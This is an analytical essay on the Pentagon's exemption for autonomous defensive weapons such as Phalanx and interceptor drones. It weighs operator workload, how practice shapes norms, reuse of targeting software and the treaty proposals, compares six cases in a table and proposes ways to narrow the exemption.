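The larger gap at borders is that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch noted this in 2023, adding that no government-wide US policy covered autonomous weapons in border control or law enforcement. A border agency would therefore not have to stretch the exception.

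### One person, many weapons

Sky Sentinel's developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Giving each its own operator around the clock would take a lot of people, which makes it tempting to have one person watch several. Attack drones are also moving toward shared operators. Just Security reports that Anduril describes teams of cheap autonomous systems under one human operator.

Suppose each turret starts an engagement every two minutes on average, at random moments, and an operator needs four seconds to check one. With ten turrets, the chance that another engagement starts during a check is about 26%. With 30 turrets, the chance is about 62%, and the checks alone would fill all the operator's time. Real raids would be worse, because drones arrive in groups and many turrets would fire at once.

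The ICRC warns that swarms, in which many weapons coordinate with one another, can behave in ways that nobody designed. It doubts that a commander could predict the effects of complex swarms well enough to limit those effects as the law requires. An operator might not know which behaviour to stop, even with plenty of time to intervene.

The best reply is that supervising 30 turrets doesn't necessarily require checking each one. If several turrets fire at the same drone, one decision about that drone covers them all, and a good display would show targets rather than turrets. An operator too overloaded to stop a wrong shot in time also doesn't meet the Pentagon's definition of supervision. Both points are right, but the second helps only if someone measures the workload before the raid. The exemption sets no maximum number of weapons per person, so a service can decide for itself that its operators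 are coping.

### When practice sets the standard

Bode and Watts make the most ambitious version of the critique. They define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour even when unwritten. In their account, militaries automated one air-defence task after another over several decades, and operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. Specialists in human-machine interaction saw the problem, and militaries changed some tactics, but nobody seriously asked whether the automation had gone too far. Governments came to accept a minimal human role as normal.

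They think this quiet acceptance undercuts the talks at the United Nations. Diplomats there may agree that people must keep "appropriate" control, but militaries have already learned from practice that a person beside an automatic launcher is appropriate. A treaty requiring human control could therefore change almost nothing.

Scharre and Horowitz argue from decades of practice with supervised air defence that a rule covering Phalanx must be misdirected. The US policy directive uses the word "appropriate" and lets its meaning depend on circumstances. Exports may spread the same standard, since the directive permits international sales and, as Human Rights Watch notes, the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

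It is hard to show that air defence caused the lower standard. Bode and Watts studied the features of 28 systems and the failures of four. That evidence can show that operators have a small role, but to show that this role became a norm, they would need evidence of officials citing air defence to justify less control over other weapons. Militaries might have reduced human control over attack drones anyway, because jamming cuts the radio link.

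The same practice can also support a stricter norm. The ICRC notes that militaries already restrict targets and surroundings to help them comply with the law. Fedorov's interceptor leaves the choice of target with a person, even though Ukraine has strong reasons to automate. What governments conclude from this practice depends partly on what they know about it, so Bode and Watts's most useful recommendation is that states disclose how crews actually use these weapons. Bode and Watts also want a treaty to make their conditions for a well-informed operator legally binding. If a treaty said only "appropriate", existing practice would determine what the word meant.

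### The same software in attack

Software that recognises a Shahed and steers an interceptor into it could recognise a truck and steer a bomb into it if given different training data. Attack drones already divide the work between operator and software in a similar way. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue by themselves if they lost the signal, according to Just Security.

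Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth also put the Pentagon's offensive and defensive uncrewed systems in a single portfolio under one manager. That could make it easier to share software between them, but it is weak evidence that anyone has moved code from an exempt gun to an attack weapon.

Supporters reply that the exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, not its code, so a weapon that attacks with borrowed software still needs the senior review. They are right, and this makes the exemption hard to abuse openly. A subtler risk is that the software's record could mislead the reviewers. It might include thousands of successful interceptions, but these would all be of objects in the sky, where few harmless things resemble a Shahed. They would reveal little about whether the software could tell an army truck from a civilian one.

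### The case for keeping the exception

Defenders of the US exemption point out that critics often exaggerate its effect. It removes one layer of review by senior officials but keeps the requirements for testing, legal review and training. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for local defence against fast or massed attacks "may be legitimate". Its stronger objection is that the directive lets the Pentagon approve weapons that target people, which would be true even without the exemption.

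Defenders can add that the limit on targets has held. The 2023 revision came after ten years of pressure for more autonomy, but it did not extend the exemption to sentry guns. This is evidence against the prediction that the exemption will inevitably keep expanding, though the limit does little to protect a helicopter's crew, because the helicopter counts as materiel.

The most important argument for the exception is about what would happen without it. If a treaty required a person to approve every shot, a government with six seconds' warning of an attack on a city would have to break the treaty or accept more deaths. Most governments would break it, and few people would blame them. Once responsible governments had broken the rule to save lives, others could more easily break it for bad reasons. States that own these weapons might also refuse to join, which would leave the treaty without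 influence over the navies and armies that matter most.

That argument justifies an exception only for attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot, not every exception that mentions defence. Even a large attack may leave time for approval. If 300 drones crossed into Ukraine over six hours, operators across the country would together have to approve one interception every 72 seconds on average, which seems manageable with Fedorov's one-click system. Approval is harder when several drones reach the same turret within a few seconds, and a narrow exception can cover those cases.

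### Six cases

The table applies four rules to six weapons. Each weapon selects its target and fires without approval, while an operator watches and can stop it. "Exempt" means not subject to the Pentagon's senior review or to the main duties in Representative Beyer's bill. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and a government lawyer might dispute several.

| Case | Pentagon exemption, 2023 | Gubrud and Altmann's treaty | ICRC's proposed limits | Beyer's bill |
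|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile aimed at a crewed ship | Exempt if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Allowed if a person would be too slow | Allowed away from civilians | Exempt |
| Patriot against a crewed fighter attacking an occupied base | Exempt on the same condition | Not allowed | Allowed away from civilians | Exempt |
| Sentry gun against a person at a fence | Needs senior review | Not allowed | Banned | Not exempt |
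| Interceptor drone against an attack drone 30 km from an occupied base | Unclear, because "local" has no set distance | Not allowed if there is time to decide | Allowed in a set area away from civilians | Exempt |
| Gun on an attacking drone boat, against a naval patrol boat | Exempt if the gun is "defending" the boat | Not allowed | Allowed away from civilians | Unclear |
| Missile that searches for a launcher about to fire | Needs senior review | Not allowed | Allowed in a set area away from civilians | Probably not exempt |

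All four rules exempt Phalanx, and none exempts the sentry gun. They differ on the cases in between. The drone boat is the strangest result, because the Pentagon's exemption covers its gun even though the gun supports an attack and protects nobody's life.

The interceptor drone shows why distance matters. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, and a jet-powered one at an assumed 150 metres per second takes more than three. An operator would normally have time to select the target, so the exemption should seldom apply to a single drone at that range, but a large group could count as a saturation attack.

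The ICRC's limits allow the strike on the launcher because they depend on the type of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, rather than on whether the weapon is defensive. Nobody can therefore loosen them by broadening the meaning of "defence". The drawback is that they permit some autonomous attacks in unpopulated areas while prohibiting a turret defending Kyiv from firing by itself.

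### Ways to narrow the exception

A closed list of targets is the simplest remedy. A rule could allow automatic fire only at missiles, rockets, shells and attack drones, and a government that wanted to add boats would have to amend the list in public. The list should name kinds of targets rather than models of weapons, which change too quickly. It would still need updating when a new threat appeared, and a slow legislature could leave crews exposed.

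Limiting automatic fire to uncrewed targets would exclude Kallenborn's tanks, as well as helicopters and patrol boats. This would usually weaken the defence only slightly, because crewed targets tend to give more warning than missiles do. Some vehicles can operate with or without a crew, and a sensor may not be able to tell whether anyone is aboard. The safer rule is to treat such a vehicle as crewed unless an operator knows otherwise. A gun could still mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, but the rule would treat that shot as an error instead of permitting it.

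A fixed area and duration would give "local" a meaning. For a base, the rule could set a maximum distance for automatic interceptions. Sky Sentinel would easily qualify. An interceptor drone 30 km away probably would not, so its operator would have to select the target. One distance will not suit every weapon, so the limit should depend on how long the threat takes to arrive, and a threat ten minutes away is not local enough to justify automatic fire.

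Expiry dates on exemptions would address gradual changes in a weapon and its use. The Pentagon normally has to reissue or cancel a directive within ten years, but Sky Sentinel went from early combat tests to shooting down jet drones in 17 months. A ten-year cycle could miss seven changes of that size. The White House now wants the directive reviewed every year, which is better, but that review would cover the policy rather than each exempt weapon. If exemptions lapsed after two or three years, the service would have to explain, before renewing one, what the gun now shoots at, where it is used, and how many guns one person watches.

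Those explanations would need logs that record the mode, the target, the warning time, and the number of weapons each operator was supervising. Militaries could keep the details secret and publish totals a year or two later. By then, the share of interceptions that a person approved would reveal little to an enemy, and it would test the claim that crews need automatic fire as often as navies and manufacturers suggest.

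The service that wants a weapon also decides whether it is exempt, a weakness that outside certification would address. Human Rights Watch has asked for more openness about the reviews and more clarity about who decides when one is necessary. The Pentagon's existing working group on autonomous weapons could confirm each exemption, though an office outside the department would be more independent. Either would take time, and Hegseth's memo treats delay as a risk in itself. In an emergency, a service could field the weapon at once under a provisional exemption that ended after, say, 90 days unless the certifier confirmed it.

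The directive's clause on uncrewed vehicles most needs narrowing, and a few extra words would be enough. Inadequate supervision is harder to fix by drafting, because a text can require a supervisor but only logs and tests can show whether that person could have stopped the gun. Controlling reuse of the software in attack weapons would require a rule on those weapons themselves, because none of these remedies covers it.
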